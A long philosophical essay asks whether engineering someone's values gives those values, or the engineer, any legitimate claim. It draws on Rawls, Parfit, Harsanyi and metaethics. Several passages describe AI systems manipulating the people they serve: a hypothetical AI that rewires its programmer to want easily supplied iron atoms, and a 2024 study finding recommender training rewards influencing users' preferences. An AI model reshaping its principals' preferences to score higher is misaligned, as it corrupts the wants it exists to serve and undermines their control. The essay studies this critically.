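# Whether rewriting another agent's values gives the rewriter a legitimate claim to the new values

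## What is being claimed when someone's values are rewritten?

What people care about changes over a lifetime. Children drop old ambitions, converts take up a faith, and a heroin habit or a head injury can make someone want things they never wanted before. Usually nobody plans these changes, but philosophers also consider cases in which one agent deliberately alters another's brain to give them new wants, then cites those wants as justification. The first agent can truthfully say that the other is getting what they want. Whether this helps justify the alteration is a question for ethics (what people owe one another), metaethics (what makes anything right or wrong, and whether that depends on what anybody wants) and the theory of well-being (what makes a person's life go better).

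### Ana and Ben

On Monday Ben wants nobody killed. That night, Ana rewires his brain without asking him. On Tuesday he wants as many people killed as possible. He thinks clearly about how to pursue this aim and doesn't feel that anything is forcing him to. Ana is the rewriter, Ben is the changed person, and his Monday and Tuesday values are his earlier and later values.

This version is so horrible that it's hard to tell whether one is objecting to Ana's trespass inside Ben's head or to the deaths that will follow. It helps to have a second version in which Ben harms no one. In *A Theory of Justice*, the political philosopher John Rawls (1999) imagined an otherwise intelligent man whose only pleasure is counting blades of grass, and who supports himself by solving difficult mathematical problems for a fee. In the harmless version, Ben wakes up on Tuesday wanting only to count blades of grass.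 He won't hurt anyone, but he has also stopped caring whether anyone else does.

Rawls used the grass-counter for a different purpose, to test his definition of a person's good. He holds that a person's good depends on the plan of life that it would be rational for that person to follow, and he thinks most rational plans will include complex activities because people tend to enjoy using their abilities. The grass-counter lacks this tendency, and Rawls concludes that counting grass really is good for him. But Rawls says we should first look for other explanations (perhaps the man counts grass to avoid dealing with people), and his verdict applies only if it is the man's nature to enjoy this and nothing else, with "no feasible way to alter his condition". Ben has had that nature since last night, and if Ana can reverse the change, he fails the last condition. So Rawls's verdict doesn't automatically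 apply to Ben, even if Ben on Tuesday feels exactly as Rawls's man does.

Not everyone accepts the verdict about the original man either. The encyclopedia entry *Wellbeing welfare utility and quality of life* uses him as an objection to the idea that people are better off when their informed desires come true. He knows that nobody is interested and that the information is useless, and he makes no mistake in logic. His desire survives all this criticism, but according to the entry, that isn't enough to make him better off when it comes true.

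### Three claims in one phrase

Suppose Ana says that she has a legitimate claim to Ben's new values. She could mean any of the following:

1. The new values have moral authority. A value has moral authority if it has standing to help settle what ought to be done, beyond its power to move the person who holds it. Call this the authority claim.
2. Ben now has a claim to the satisfaction of his new values. Call this Ben's claim.
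3. Ana may cite the new values in her defence, rely on them when she decides what to do, or benefit from them. Call this Ana's claim.

Any one of these could be true while the other two are false.

In the harmless version of the case, Ben is wretched on Tuesday unless he is counting, so the park keeper opens the gate for him an hour early. Perhaps she owes him some such kindness. But she can be kind to Ben without sharing his value, just as someone can carry a spider out of the room for a frightened friend without agreeing that it is dangerous. If the value itself had authority, the keeper would have some reason to care about uncounted lawns even when Ben had forgotten them, and some reason to count them herself. As far as anyone can see, she has no such reason. Her kindness to Ben also doesn't give Ana any rights.

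Reversing the murder case isolates authority. On Monday Ben wants people killed, and Ana rewires him so that on Tuesday he wants nobody killed. Nearly everyone will say that the Tuesday value has authority, but it had that authority before Ana rewired him and would have had it if she never had. If somebody then murders a stranger in another city, the murderer wrongs the stranger and frustrates what Ben wants, but Ben hardly has a grievance of his own. Ana still changed Ben's values without asking him, so it remains open whether she may cite the outcome in her defence.

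A case that isolates Ana's claim is harder to construct. Suppose that counting grass has no moral importance and that nobody owes Ben any help with it. He fills notebooks with tallies and drops them in a public bin, where a botanist who has a use for them may take them. If anyone may take what is in the bin, then Ana may too, and she benefits from the values she put into Ben. Many people will feel that Ana in particular should not take them. That is a view about Ana and her conduct, and someone could hold it whatever they thought about counting grass.

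Some parts of Ana's claim can also hold without the others. On Tuesday morning it may well be right for her to drive Ben to the park, since he now wants to be there. In doing so she relies on his later values, but it doesn't follow that she may use them to justify what she did on Monday night.

It is easy to design a system that conflates all of this. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Morality as Fixed Computation* describes an AI whose designer tries to give it the principle "Do what I want". The AI scores the world by how strongly its programmer wants a thing and how much of that thing exists. If the programmer weakly wants X and the world has 20 units of X, the score is 20. If he strongly wants Y and the world has 30 units of Y, the score is 60. X is hard to obtain, while Y could be something stable and easy to supply, like iron atoms. The AI therefore scores higher by altering the programmer so that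 he strongly wants Y and then making lots of it.

Under this scoring rule, an outcome is good only because it satisfies wants. The new want therefore counts in full, the programmer counts as well served, and the rewriting counts as correct. Yudkowsky objects that people don't judge futures this way, because if they did, they would ask someone to make them want something easy to get.

### What counts as a change of value

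A value is a relatively stable concern by which a person judges what is worth doing, as distinct from a passing urge. A preference, or want, is narrower. It ranks one outcome above another. Ben's Monday value gives him many preferences, such as for a slower road past the school over a faster one, or for a working ambulance over a broken one. The rewiring reverses many of these, but it could leave his preference for tea over coffee unchanged.

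A person's preferences can reverse while the value behind them stays the same. Suppose that instead of rewiring Ben's brain, Ana shows him forged evidence that the passengers on a certain ship carry a plague that will kill millions unless someone sinks the ship. Ben now wants the passengers dead *because* he still wants as few people killed as possible. If he learns that the evidence was forged, he will drop the plan in horror. The rewired Ben isn't relying on forged evidence, so he can accept every true thing that anyone tells him about his victims and still carry on.

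A genuine value change, then, is a change in what a person cares about for its own sake, where the person's older concerns plus new information would not justify the new concern. New information can still cause such a change. Suppose a sociable man learns from a letter that someone he loved has died, and he loses all taste for company. He didn't learn that parties were a poor means to some further end; he stopped caring about company for its own sake. To tell whether a change is genuine, one has to ask whether what the person learned, together with what he already cared about, gives him grounds for the new want.

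The economists George Stigler and Gary Becker argued in 1977 that stable tastes shared by everybody can explain apparent changes of taste. Their heroin addict has always wanted "euphoria", and heroin is an input for producing it. One could treat Ben the same way, by saying that he always wanted a certain satisfaction and that after Monday night killing is the way to get it. But one could explain any change by adding a deeper want after the fact, so adding one doesn't help us predict what Ben will do next. It also seems to get Monday's Ben wrong. He wanted people to stay alive, and he would not have accepted a pleasant feeling about it as a substitute.

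Some cases are borderline. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay pointed out that people do sometimes adjust their wants to what is easy to get. They study ascetic philosophies, and they would be unlikely to refuse a pill that made vegetable juice taste like a milkshake. Another commenter replied that such people change only the wants that serve as means and leave the deeper ones alone. That seems right for the pill, since someone who takes it to eat better cares about their health before and after, and a liking for juice is more a preference than a value. It is less clear for the ascetic, because a person who sets out to live simply may come to care about entirely different things.

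The pill-taker also wants to like the juice. Philosophers call this desire about a desire a second-order desire, and the standard discussion is Harry Frankfurt's 1971 paper "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person". An MIT OpenCourseWare lecture handout on the paper gives the example of wanting to want to concentrate on one's work. When someone wants a particular desire to be the one that moves them, Frankfurt calls this a second-order volition. He illustrates it with two addicts who both want the drug and also want not to take it. The unwilling addict wants to be moved by the second desire, while the wanton addict has no preference between the two.

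This matters for Ben because Ana could do a shallow job or a thorough one. After a shallow job, Ben wakes with a craving to kill and is appalled by it, like the unwilling addict. His earlier values are still there, and he begs Ana to undo what she did. The craving may not be one of his values at all. The example assumes that Ana does a thorough job, with the grass as well as the killing. Ben wants to kill, wants to be moved by that desire, and would resist anyone who tried to take it away.

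### Before, after, and the moment of decision

Ben has different values before and after the change, and a decision about him can come at either time. When Ana decides on Monday night whether to rewire him, his present values are opposed to killing, and the murderous ones are only a forecast. When the police decide on Tuesday what to do about him, the murderous values are present and Monday's are past. So "go by the values that Ben holds now" picks out different values on each day. This is awkward for the present-values view, on which only values held at present count in deciding what ought to be done, though whether the murder version refutes that view takes a separate argument.

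Another commenter under the essay raised the same difficulty on a larger scale. Suppose someone reprograms all of humanity to like murder, both as killers and as victims. What should an AI that serves humanity do next? It could follow people's original values, either by reprogramming everyone back or by leaving them as they are and stopping the murders by force, which would cause a great deal of distress. Or it could follow their new values and start creating extra people to be murdered.

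In the same discussion, the philosopher Toby Ord asked what happens to the meaning of "should" when a person's preferences change. Did the person mean something different by "I should" before and after the change, or were they mistaken at one of the two times? When Ben says on Tuesday that he should go ahead with the killing, he may be contradicting what he said on Monday, or he may be using "should" in a different sense.

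Asking Ben doesn't settle the question, because his answer depends on the values he holds when he is asked. On Monday he says that Ana must not change him, and on Tuesday, after she has, he says that nobody must change him back. Suppose the old Ben would kill nobody over the coming year and the new Ben would kill ten people. Ben prefers his old self on Monday, when he thinks zero deaths is better than ten, and his new self on Tuesday, when he thinks the reverse. Someone who holds a value will usually do more to further it than someone who has lost it, so a person who judges by that value will usually favour keeping it. The same reasoning applies to the harmless version, since a restored Ben would count much less grass.

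This is only a tendency. An unwilling addict would be glad to lose her craving, and many people would welcome a stronger wish to work. But Ana chose Ben's later values, and if she is careful, she can choose ones he will want to keep. His two answers then cancel out, even if both are sincere. To go further, we need either a reason to favor his answer on one day over the other, or a basis for judging other than his answers, such as what the values are for or how he came to have them.

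## Does the engineered murderer refute the view that only present values count?

Ben opposes killing on Monday and wants to kill on Tuesday. The present-values view resolves this conflict by counting only what he values now, so on Tuesday it counts his wish to kill and ignores his earlier opposition. This partly refutes the view, but less than many people will think, because "present" can mean three different things here and the argument for the view is better than this case makes it seem.

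### Why start from present values?

Suppose that Ben, before Ana rewrites his values, is wondering whether to give up meat. He can ask what his grandmother would have said, or try to guess what he will care about at sixty, but he can only use his present concerns to decide how much either matters. If he defers to his grandmother, it is because he respects her judgement now, just as he would save for old age because he cares now about the old man he will become. A consideration that connects with none of his present concerns can't move him, so he can't deliberate from it.

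Subjectivists think that a person's reasons for acting come from that person's desires. Shemmer's *Subjectivism about Future Reasons or The Guise of Caring* describes some subjectivists who think that only current desires are fundamental sources of reasons. Next year's desires can still matter on this view, but not fundamentally, and only if the person cares about them now.

Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, gives the idea a more exact form, which he calls the present-aim theory. He describes three versions:

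- On the instrumental version, what each of us has most reason to do is whatever would best fulfil our present desires. Stronger desires weigh more, though several weak ones can outweigh a strong one, and desires for mere means don't count.
- On the deliberative version, what matters is what a person would want, at the time of acting, if they knew the relevant facts, thought clearly and were free from distorting influences.
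- On the critical version, some desires are irrational in themselves and give no good reason for acting, however clearly the person thinks. There may also be desires that everyone is irrational not to have.

Ben on Tuesday knows the facts and thinks clearly, so on the instrumental version he has most reason to kill, and the deliberative version seems to give the same answer. Parfit has a similar case, based on David Hume's claim that someone who would rather see the whole world destroyed than get a scratch on one finger isn't going against reason. Suppose that someone has this preference after careful thought and owns a Doomsday Machine. On the deliberative version, it would be rational for them to switch it on to avoid a scratch. Parfit thinks anyone who finds this unbelievable should move to the critical version, which he supports.

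All of this is about what is rational, which Parfit separates from what is morally right. He allows that when morality and one's present aims conflict, it may be rational to follow either. So someone could accept the instrumental version, admit that Ben has most reason to kill, and still hold that killing would be monstrous. The engineered murderer is a problem only for a stronger view, on which present values settle what ought to be done and no further moral question remains.

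The argument about deliberation doesn't establish that stronger view. A detective can only reason from the beliefs she has, and she has to rely on some of them to test the others. She may still be wrong that the butler did it. In the same way, Ben can only deliberate from the values he has, and those values may still be bad. Someone who thinks that values, unlike beliefs, can't be mistaken needs a separate argument for that.

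### Gandhi's pill

Bostrom and Yudkowsky, in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, imagine offering Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. He refuses because he knows he would then probably kill people, which he doesn't currently want to do. They use the example to explain why an AI that could rewrite its own code wouldn't necessarily make itself hostile.

Gandhi values people's lives, including the lives of those who would die after he had stopped caring about them. So he doesn't conclude that killing will be fine after he takes the pill just because he will want to do it by then. This matters in defending the present-values view, because critics sometimes describe it as the view that people should care only about the present moment. Gandhi's present values cover the rest of his life, including the part in which he would no longer hold them.

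But this explanation works just as well for refusals that nobody admires. In *Gandhi, murder pills, and mental illness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, erratio (2010) compares Gandhi with Charlie, who is very depressed and certain that life is meaningless. Charlie turns down a permanent cure without side effects because he doesn't want his future self to live under the delusion that everything is fine. His reasoning has the same form as Gandhi's, yet people tend to feel that the two cases differ, and erratio asks why.

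Some of the difference may come from Charlie's other beliefs and values. He may be wrong about what his life will be like. One commenter on the post also suggested that he might care about his family, who suffer because of his depression, and take the pill for their sake. But suppose we offer a peace pill to a murderer who has all the facts and cares about nobody. He knows that if he stops wanting to kill people, he will probably stop killing them, and he doesn't want that. So he refuses for the same reason as Gandhi. Gandhi's refusal shows that he is consistent, but so is the murderer, so we need something else to show that Gandhi's values are better.

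erratio also asks whether it could be right to force the pill on Gandhi if he were the only person able to kill a researcher who is about to complete an unfriendly AI. Gandhi's present values seem to tell against it. But everyone else on Earth has present values too, and most of them would like to go on living. The present-values view is therefore incomplete until we know *whose* present values are supposed to count. Parfit's theory is about the agent's own. A moral version could instead add up everyone's, as many utilitarians do.

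### The argument in steps

One way to avoid this complication is to have Ana rewire everybody. The argument then goes like this:

1. Only present values settle what ought to be done.
2. Ana engineers everyone to want mass murder.
3. So, once she has done this, mass murder ought to be done.
4. But it is false that mass murder ought to be done, even then.

Premise 2 only describes the case, so if 3 follows from 1 and 2, and 3 is false, then 1 is false.

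Ana does have to do a thorough job. If people still want their own children alive more than they want anybody dead, then their present values may tell them to leave each other alone. So let the new desire be strong enough to outweigh whatever else they care about. (Whether they also want to die themselves makes a difference, which we'll come to.)

A defender of the view might object that we call step 4 false because we are judging by our own peaceful values, and that the engineered people would disagree. That is true, but everyone judges by their own values. If doing so disqualified a judgement, it would also disqualify the engineered people's judgement and the defender's own reasons for holding the present-values view.

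She might also say that the case is too bizarre for our reactions to tell us much, but there are more realistic cases like it. Suppose that years of propaganda have made nearly everyone in a town want the local minority dead. Nobody has touched the townspeople's brains, and their hatred is as sincere as their other values. Most of us don't think that the killings become right once enough of the town wants them. She could reply that the townspeople wouldn't want this if they knew the facts. The brain surgery example is useful mainly because it rules out that reply by removing the false beliefs that usually come with hatred.

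### When is the present?

Suppose first that "present" means the time when someone acts. Then the values that count on Tuesday are the values held on Tuesday, so mass murder ought to be done that day. Step 3 follows, and the argument refutes the view.

Even so, this kind of view wouldn't permit Ana to do the rewiring. She acts on Monday night, when nearly everyone still opposes killing, and by those values she ought to leave people's brains alone. So someone who holds the view in this sense has to say that Ana does something terribly wrong on Monday night, and that from Tuesday morning everybody ought to carry out her plan.

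A different rule, easily confused with this one, does favour Ana. Suppose that on Monday night she scores the next 100 days, rating each day by the values that people will have *on that day*. If she leaves people alone, they will want nobody killed, but some murders will still happen, so each day scores 6 out of 10. If she rewires them, they will want killings and get most of the ones they want, so each day scores 9. The totals are 600 without the rewiring and 900 with it, so under this rule she should rewire them. If she scores all 100 days by Monday's values instead, the days full of killing score close to zero and the rewiring looks like a catastrophe. Gandhi scores the future in this second way, while the AI that made its programmer want iron atoms used something closer to the first.

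People who design AI systems face the same choice. They usually represent a person's preferences with one fixed reward function, a rule that scores each outcome, even though real preferences change and an AI system can influence them. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) examines whether such systems should satisfy our past, present or future preferences. It finds that common methods, including those used to train recommender systems, most resemble objectives that reward a system for influencing its users' preferences or locking them in place. So the choice of which preferences to satisfy matters in practice, and designers can make it without noticing.

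"Present" could also mean the time at which somebody is judging. When we think about the engineered murderers, the present values are ours, and by our values it is wrong for them to kill on Tuesday. It makes no difference if we add to the story that Ana rewires us too, because we are still assessing the story with the values we have while we tell it. Step 3 no longer follows, and the argument fails. (Some philosophers build this into the meaning of "right" by fixing the word to the values that its speakers actually have.)

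A judge engineered to have murderous values would conclude from them that the killing ought to go ahead. She and we would each think our own answer better, and the view that only present values count gives no reason to prefer either. Someone could accept this and still fight her as hard as they can, because their own values favor doing so. But when most people say that the murders would be wrong, they mean a good deal more than that the murders conflict with their own values.

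The last possibility is that "present" means before the change. People have something like this in mind when they say that Ben's *real* values are the ones he had on Monday. On this reading, the killing is wrong on Tuesday because people opposed it on Monday. But by Tuesday those are past values, so this is really a rival view, on which earlier values keep their authority after the person has lost them. It is still the natural thing to say about the engineered murderer, so we should check whether it is true.

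### A murderer made peaceful

In the reverse case, everyone wants mass murder on Monday, and overnight Ana rewires them all to want peace. Before he goes to bed, Ben suspects that something is wrong, so he puts a loaded gun in a drawer and leaves a note in which he asks whoever he is in the morning to use it. On Tuesday Ben reads the note and is horrified. If his earlier values keep their authority, he ought to use the gun.

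I doubt that anybody believes this, and saying that Ana had no right to change Ben can't help. Perhaps she had no right, and Ben may have a complaint against her, but the neighbours should still be safe from the gun.

Here are the two cases side by side:

| When is "present"? | Peaceful people made murderous: should they kill on Tuesday? | Murderous people made peaceful: should they kill on Tuesday? |
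|---|---|---|
| The time of the act | Yes | No |
| The time of judging, if the judge opposes murder | No | No |
| The time of judging, if the judge favours murder | Yes | Yes |
| Before the change | No | Yes |

Both answers are acceptable only in the row where the judge already opposes murder. She gets both cases right because of *what* she values. If we keep the same rule about time but give her different values, she gets both wrong.

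The mirror case also shows why Parfit's deliberative version can't solve the problem by treating all rewiring as a distorting influence. That version asks what a person would want if they were free from such influences. Without Ana's rewiring, the murderous Ben would not want to kill anybody, so he would have no reason to. But without the rewiring in the mirror case, the peaceful Ben would want to kill people. To get the right answer both times, we have to count the rewiring as distorting only when it makes Ben worse. Parfit makes a similar point about thinking clearly. A theorist could define "thinking clearly" so that nobody who thinks clearly has an irrational desire, but she would first have to decide which desires are irrational.

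The critical version can address the desire itself. Parfit suggests that it is irrational to desire something that is in no respect worth desiring, and more irrational to desire something worth avoiding. A critical theorist could say that murder is worth avoiding and that Ben's desire therefore gives him no reason to kill. But Parfit's clearest examples of irrational concern involve arbitrary lines. One man cares about all his future pains except those that will fall on a Tuesday. Another cares greatly about anyone who lives within a mile of his home and hardly at all about people just beyond it. Ben draws no such line, because he wants everyone dead. Parfit also grants that a person with no concern for others may be deplorable without being irrational, and he leaves open whether reason requires all of us to care about other people's needs.

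If it does, the critical theorist can reject step 3. But she then saves the view by excluding some present values before considering the rest. She needs a reason to exclude them, and it can't be that they aren't present.

### Do the victims explain it?

A simpler explanation of our reaction is that the victims want to live. If everyone's present values count, so do the victims', and perhaps the mass murder is wrong because it goes so strongly against what they want. The present-values view would then give the right answer, as long as Ana doesn't rewrite the victims' values too.

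Suppose someone engineers 1,000 people, each of whom wants a particular killing with strength 10. The victim wants to live with strength 1,000, a hundred times as strongly as any one of them wants her dead. If we simply add up the wants, we get 1,000 × 10 = 10,000 for the killing and 1,000 against it, so the sum favours killing her by 9,000. With 100 engineered people the two sides would tie, and a 101st would tip the sum in favour of the killing.

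We could insist that the victim's wish to live is much stronger than that, say 50,000. Then Ana needs a little over 5,000 people, or the same 1,000 people with a stronger desire. Because she designs the brains, she can outweigh any number we choose. Averaging over the people doesn't help either, since the average has the same sign as the total.

We seem to have gone wrong by letting the 1,000 people vote on somebody else's life. Sen and Williams (1982), in *Utilitarianism and beyond*, describe a milder case. Mr A doesn't want to read a certain book, and he wants even more strongly that Ms B should not read it. The strength of his second desire needn't make it more important morally, because each person's reading is their own business. If we apply this to the killing, the victim's wish settles the matter, whatever the 1,000 want.

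That answer is sensible, but it relies on the victim's right to decide about her own life, no matter what anyone else wants or how strongly they want it. If that right depends on people's present support for it, Ana could remove it along with everything else. If it doesn't, present values aren't the only thing that settles what ought to be done.

Suppose Ana also engineers the victim, who wakes up on Tuesday wanting to die at the hands of the 1,000, as calmly and sincerely as they want to kill her. Nobody's present wishes now oppose the killing. Some people will find this case less clear than the original, because a victim's willingness usually matters, and perhaps part of our horror at the original was on behalf of people who were begging to be left alone. But most of that horror remains. A newborn baby may want things, but she has no strong and settled preference about living to be eighty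 that we could weigh against the 10,000. We don't think this makes killing her easier to justify.

### Harsanyi's exclusion

The economist John Harsanyi defended a form of utilitarianism that faces this problem directly. In "Morality and the theory of rational behaviour", which Sen and Williams reprinted in the same collection, he defines what is good for society in terms of people's own preferences. His principle of preference autonomy is that the ultimate test of what is good or bad for someone can only be that person's own wants.

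Harsanyi separates a person's manifest preferences, which show in their behaviour, from their *true* preferences, the ones they would have if they had all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest possible care and were in the best state of mind for a rational choice. He counts only true preferences. This rules out many wants, including the desire to murder someone because of a lie or a lost temper, but it still counts the desire of the engineered murderer, who has no false beliefs and is perfectly calm.

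His way of measuring the strength of a preference may even make things worse. He says one sign that people feel strongly about something is that they will take large risks for it, and his example is someone who risks his life escaping from a despotic government to get a university education. Ana's murderers would also risk their lives, so by this measure their preferences would count as strong too.

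So Harsanyi also excludes "all clearly antisocial preferences, such as sadism, envy, resentment, and malice", though he accepts that some of these may be people's true preferences. He argues that our moral commitments to other people rest on general goodwill and human sympathy, and no amount of goodwill towards one person can oblige me to help him hurt another out of malice. On this view, the malicious person still belongs to the moral community, but the hostile part of his personality doesn't count.

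This works in the numerical example. If the 1,000 people want the killing out of malice, their 10,000 falls to zero, leaving only the victim's 1,000, so she lives.

Sen and Williams, in their introduction to the collection, raise several difficulties with excluding antisocial preferences. It isn't clear which preferences are antisocial. If the word covers every preference whose satisfaction interferes with someone else's, it covers ordinary competition, such as two people wanting the same job. If it covers every negative attitude to other people's preferences, it covers many moral attitudes, including Harsanyi's own objection to envy. The exclusion also creates a mathematical difficulty, because Harsanyi derives his measure of utility from a consistent and complete set of preferences, and once the malicious ones are removed, the rest may no longer be consistent enough to give a scale.

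Their main point is that no formal test will pick out the preferences Harsanyi wants to exclude, because his reason for excluding them is moral. He seems half aware of this. In a footnote he mentions the philosopher Leonard Nelson, who held that we only have to respect people's *legitimate* interests, and he regrets that Nelson gave no clear formal criterion for identifying them. In *von Neumann/Morgenstern Decision Making and Harsanyi's Theory of Justice*, Heath (1988) makes a related objection, arguing that Harsanyi makes his theory inconsistent and potentially hostile to individual liberty by leaving out choices made rashly or in strong excitement. This objection concerns a different exclusion and is arguably less damaging, because a person who chose rashly may later agree that the choice wasn't what they wanted, whereas the engineered murderer never will.

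Harsanyi has a good reply to the charge that he smuggled in an outside standard. On his account, the reason to satisfy other people's preferences is goodwill towards them, and goodwill never gave anyone a reason to help with cruelty. The exclusion of cruel preferences therefore comes from the same source as the rule that preferences count.

I find this convincing as a defence of Harsanyi, but it doesn't rescue the present-values view. Suppose Ana has removed goodwill from everybody. If the antisocial preferences still don't count, then goodwill is a standard that holds even when nobody has any, and present values aren't the only thing that matters. If those preferences do count, they are no longer excluded in the case where we needed to exclude them.

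Harsanyi's exclusion of antisocial preferences also fails to cover some of Ana's murderers. Ben might bear nobody any ill will and want people dead the way a collector wants a complete set of stamps, in which case it's unclear whether his preference is "clearly antisocial" or just extremely dangerous. And if the victim wants to die, *her* preference isn't malicious at all. Excluding the killers' 10,000 still leaves her 1,000, which now counts in favour of the killing. To rule out the killing, Harsanyi would have to say that her wish is bad or ask how she came to have it.

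### The same argument with grass

We can test how much the argument proves by replacing murder with counting grass. Suppose that Ana engineers everyone to want nothing more than to count blades of grass. If only present values settle what ought to be done, then once she has done this, everyone ought to count grass. That conclusion is much harder to reject than the one about murder. It would be a sad world, and we have good reason to stop Ana from creating it. But once people have these values, most of us would probably let them count, as long as someone provided food.

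The murder case doesn't show that engineered values count for nothing. If Ana's involvement were enough to cancel a value, the grass-counters' wishes would be as worthless as the murderers', and they don't seem to be. The murders would also seem just as wrong without Ana, if a solar storm had scrambled everyone's brain and left them wanting mass murder, or if people had evolved to want it. So our verdict on the murders can't depend on the engineering.

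The case does refute the claim that the values people hold when they act are always enough to make the act right, because mass murder is a strong counterexample.

On a weaker view, someone's present values settle what he ought to do as long as they are harmless. That handles both cases so far, but a variation on the grass-counter case raises a problem for it. Suppose that a small child falls into a pond in the park. The nearest counter could wade in and pull her out, but he would lose his place. He doesn't care about the child, though he doesn't wish her any harm. If only his own present values count, he ought to carry on counting. If the child's wish to get out of the water also counts, he ought to save her, but then her wish has a claim on him that doesn't depend on his caring about it. The critical theorist can get the same result by saying that reason requires him to care about other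 people's needs, which is the claim that Parfit left open.

Another of Parfit's examples helps explain why we would be kind to the grass-counters without thinking that grass matters. A claustrophobic person in a locked room may know that he is in no danger, and his desire to get out may be irrational. But the desire makes him intensely dislike being there, which gives him a good reason to leave. A grass-counter who is wretched indoors has the same kind of reason to go to the park. We could accept this and still be undecided about whether his desire to count would deserve any weight if he would feel fine without counting.

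## Can changing minds change what is right?

Most of us think murder would still be wrong if Ana rewired everyone on Earth, including herself, to favour it. If that is right, something other than those people's values must make it wrong, and philosophers disagree about what that could be.

### Facts that stay where they are

Moral realists think there are moral facts that hold whatever anybody believes or wants. On their view, Ana changes what people think about murder, but murder is as wrong as before. Similarly, if she rewired everybody to believe that the Moon is hollow, they would all be mistaken.

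It is hard to see how anyone on the rewired Earth would find out that their moral beliefs were wrong. An astronomer there could discover her mistake about the Moon by recording how moonquakes travel through it, but nobody has an instrument that detects wrongness. People check their moral beliefs against their sense of what is horrible, and Ana has altered that sense, so their beliefs seem right to them. Our beliefs seem right to us too, and we check them in the same way, so how do we know that nobody rewired us last night? The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Metaethics* lists whether there are moral facts and how we learn about them among the field's basic questions. Our feeling of certainty is weaker evidence about moral facts the more independent those facts are of our minds.

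A realist can reply that this is ordinary scepticism. We can't prove that nobody implanted our memories of breakfast, but we still believe we had breakfast. That seems a fair answer to the bare possibility of a secret Ana, but it is weaker if something really did shape our values without regard to their truth. Sharon Street's 2006 paper "A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value" argues that natural selection did. Ancestors who cared about their children left more descendants, so we care about ours. If selection had nothing to do with the moral facts, our values would match them only by luck. A realist could instead say that selection favoured ancestors who could detect moral facts, but that is a scientific claim, and Street thinks it is a worse explanation than the simpler one that caring for children helped people to reproduce.

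Some realists answer that survival really is good, so a process that made us value survival pushed us towards the truth. But the rewired people could defend Ana's surgery in the same way. They would say that murder really is good, so the surgery pushed them towards the truth.

Changing people's judgements about a massacre may not require surgery. Yudkowsky's *The Moral Void* (2008) describes a 1966 study in which the psychologist Georges Tamarin told 1,066 schoolchildren the biblical story of Joshua destroying Jericho and killing everyone in it. Of these children, 66% approved and 26% totally disapproved. When he told 168 other children the same story about a "General Lin" in ancient China, 7% approved and 75% totally disapproved. The first group may simply have believed that God had a good reason, in which case the two groups could have had the same values. Still, a child who approved of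 Joshua probably didn't feel that the name had affected their judgement.

*Could Anything Be Right?* (2008), another of Yudkowsky's essays, borrows an example from the philosopher Donald Davidson. Someone who thinks that beavers are pure white, live in deserts and weigh 300 pounds has no beliefs about beavers at all, not even false ones. Similarly, we can't be wrong about everything in morality. This affects what a realist can say about the rewired world. If Ana changes only people's view of murder, they still agree with us about promises and fair shares, and we can call them mistaken about murder. If she changes all their moral beliefs, then by Davidson's principle they no longer have any beliefs about right and wrong, so we can't call them mistaken.

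Independent facts might even favour the murderers. *The Moral Void* asks what we would do if we found morality written on a stone tablet and the inscription was "pain is good". One commenter answered that he would follow the tablet and call his own intuition wrong, because that is what "morality" means, but most of us would rather reject the tablet.

A realist can reject the story. If basic moral truths couldn't have been otherwise, a tablet in praise of pain is like a tablet on which seven is an even number. *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Arbital, objects to a cruder realism, on which rightness is an invisible tag attached to events, because swapping the tags shouldn't be able to make it good to murder 12-year-olds. But few realists believe in such tags. They can hold that murder is wrong because of what it does to the victim, which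 Ana hasn't changed.

### Letting rightness move

Simple subjectivists think "murder is wrong" means "I disapprove of murder". This avoids the problem of how Ben could find out what is wrong, since he can usually discover what he disapproves of by asking himself. But on this account, "If I came to approve of murder, murder would be right" means "If I came to approve of murder, I would approve of murder", which is trivially true. The subjectivist therefore has to agree that a pill could make murder right by making her approve of it.

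Relativists judge an act by the standards of a group rather than an individual. In a common version of relativism, an act is right if the standards of the society in which it happens permit it. On this view, Ben acts wrongly while Ana has rewired only him, because the rest of the town still condemns killing. Once she has rewired nearly everybody, he acts rightly, and the last peaceful resident acts wrongly by hiding the neighbours' children, even though nothing about the children has changed.

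People are often drawn to relativism because they value tolerance and don't want to assume that their own customs are the correct ones. That is a good attitude toward differences in customs such as funerals. But tolerance is also a value, and the people in this town no longer hold it.

A relativist could instead judge acts by the standards of the speaker's society. We could then condemn the murders even if the society where they happened approved of them. But we would have to accept that if our own society came to approve of murder, murder would be right. Subjectivism has the same problem with an individual's approval.

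### Fixing the word

Subjectivism can be repaired so that rightness stays linked to our values but doesn't change when they do. The repair uses a rule with two blanks, Right(values, act), which gives "yes" if those values favour the act and "no" if they don't. A simple subjectivist fills in the first blank with the values people have in whatever situation she is imagining. For the rewired world, she uses the rewired values, so Right(rewired values, murder) is "yes".

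The repair works like this:

1. Take the values that we, the people now speaking, actually have.
2. Put them in the first blank and leave them there. This gives a rule with only one blank, Right-by-our-values(act).
3. Use the word "right" for that rule.
4. Imagine the rewired world and apply the rule to what happens in it. For murder, the result is "no".

People's new brains still matter at step 4, but only as facts about their world. If they are miserable unless they kill, their misery can count as a reason to change them, because we care about misery.

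Yudkowsky's *The Meaning of Right* (2008) defends the view that changing someone's mind does not change what is right. On his account, what is right depends on whether a child lives, whether anyone else is killed, whether people are happy and in control of their lives, and much more that nobody could write out in full. If someone slipped him a pill that made him want to kill people, he might kill them, but he would then be acting on something other than morality. Arbital compares this with counting apples. A pill could convince you that there were eight apples when there were six, or make you stop counting and do something else, but there would still be six.

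In step 1, "our values" can't mean only a list of what we approve of today, because then nobody could discover that the list was wrong. Arbital gives the example of the Ancient Greeks instructing a superintelligent machine, and suggests they would have asked for glorious deaths in battle. Yudkowsky therefore includes in our values the arguments that would change our minds if we heard them. A slaveholder may already care about something that counts against slavery, even if he has never worked out that it does.

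Philosophers would probably describe the repair as making "right" a rigid designator, a term that picks out the same thing in every situation we describe. If English speakers had used "seven" for the number six, a box of half a dozen eggs would still hold six eggs, because we describe their world in our own language. In *By Which It May Be Judged* (2012), Yudkowsky says he doesn't see his view that way, because he cares about the thing he wants to discuss and considers the word superficial. On either account, what is right stays the same in the rewired world.

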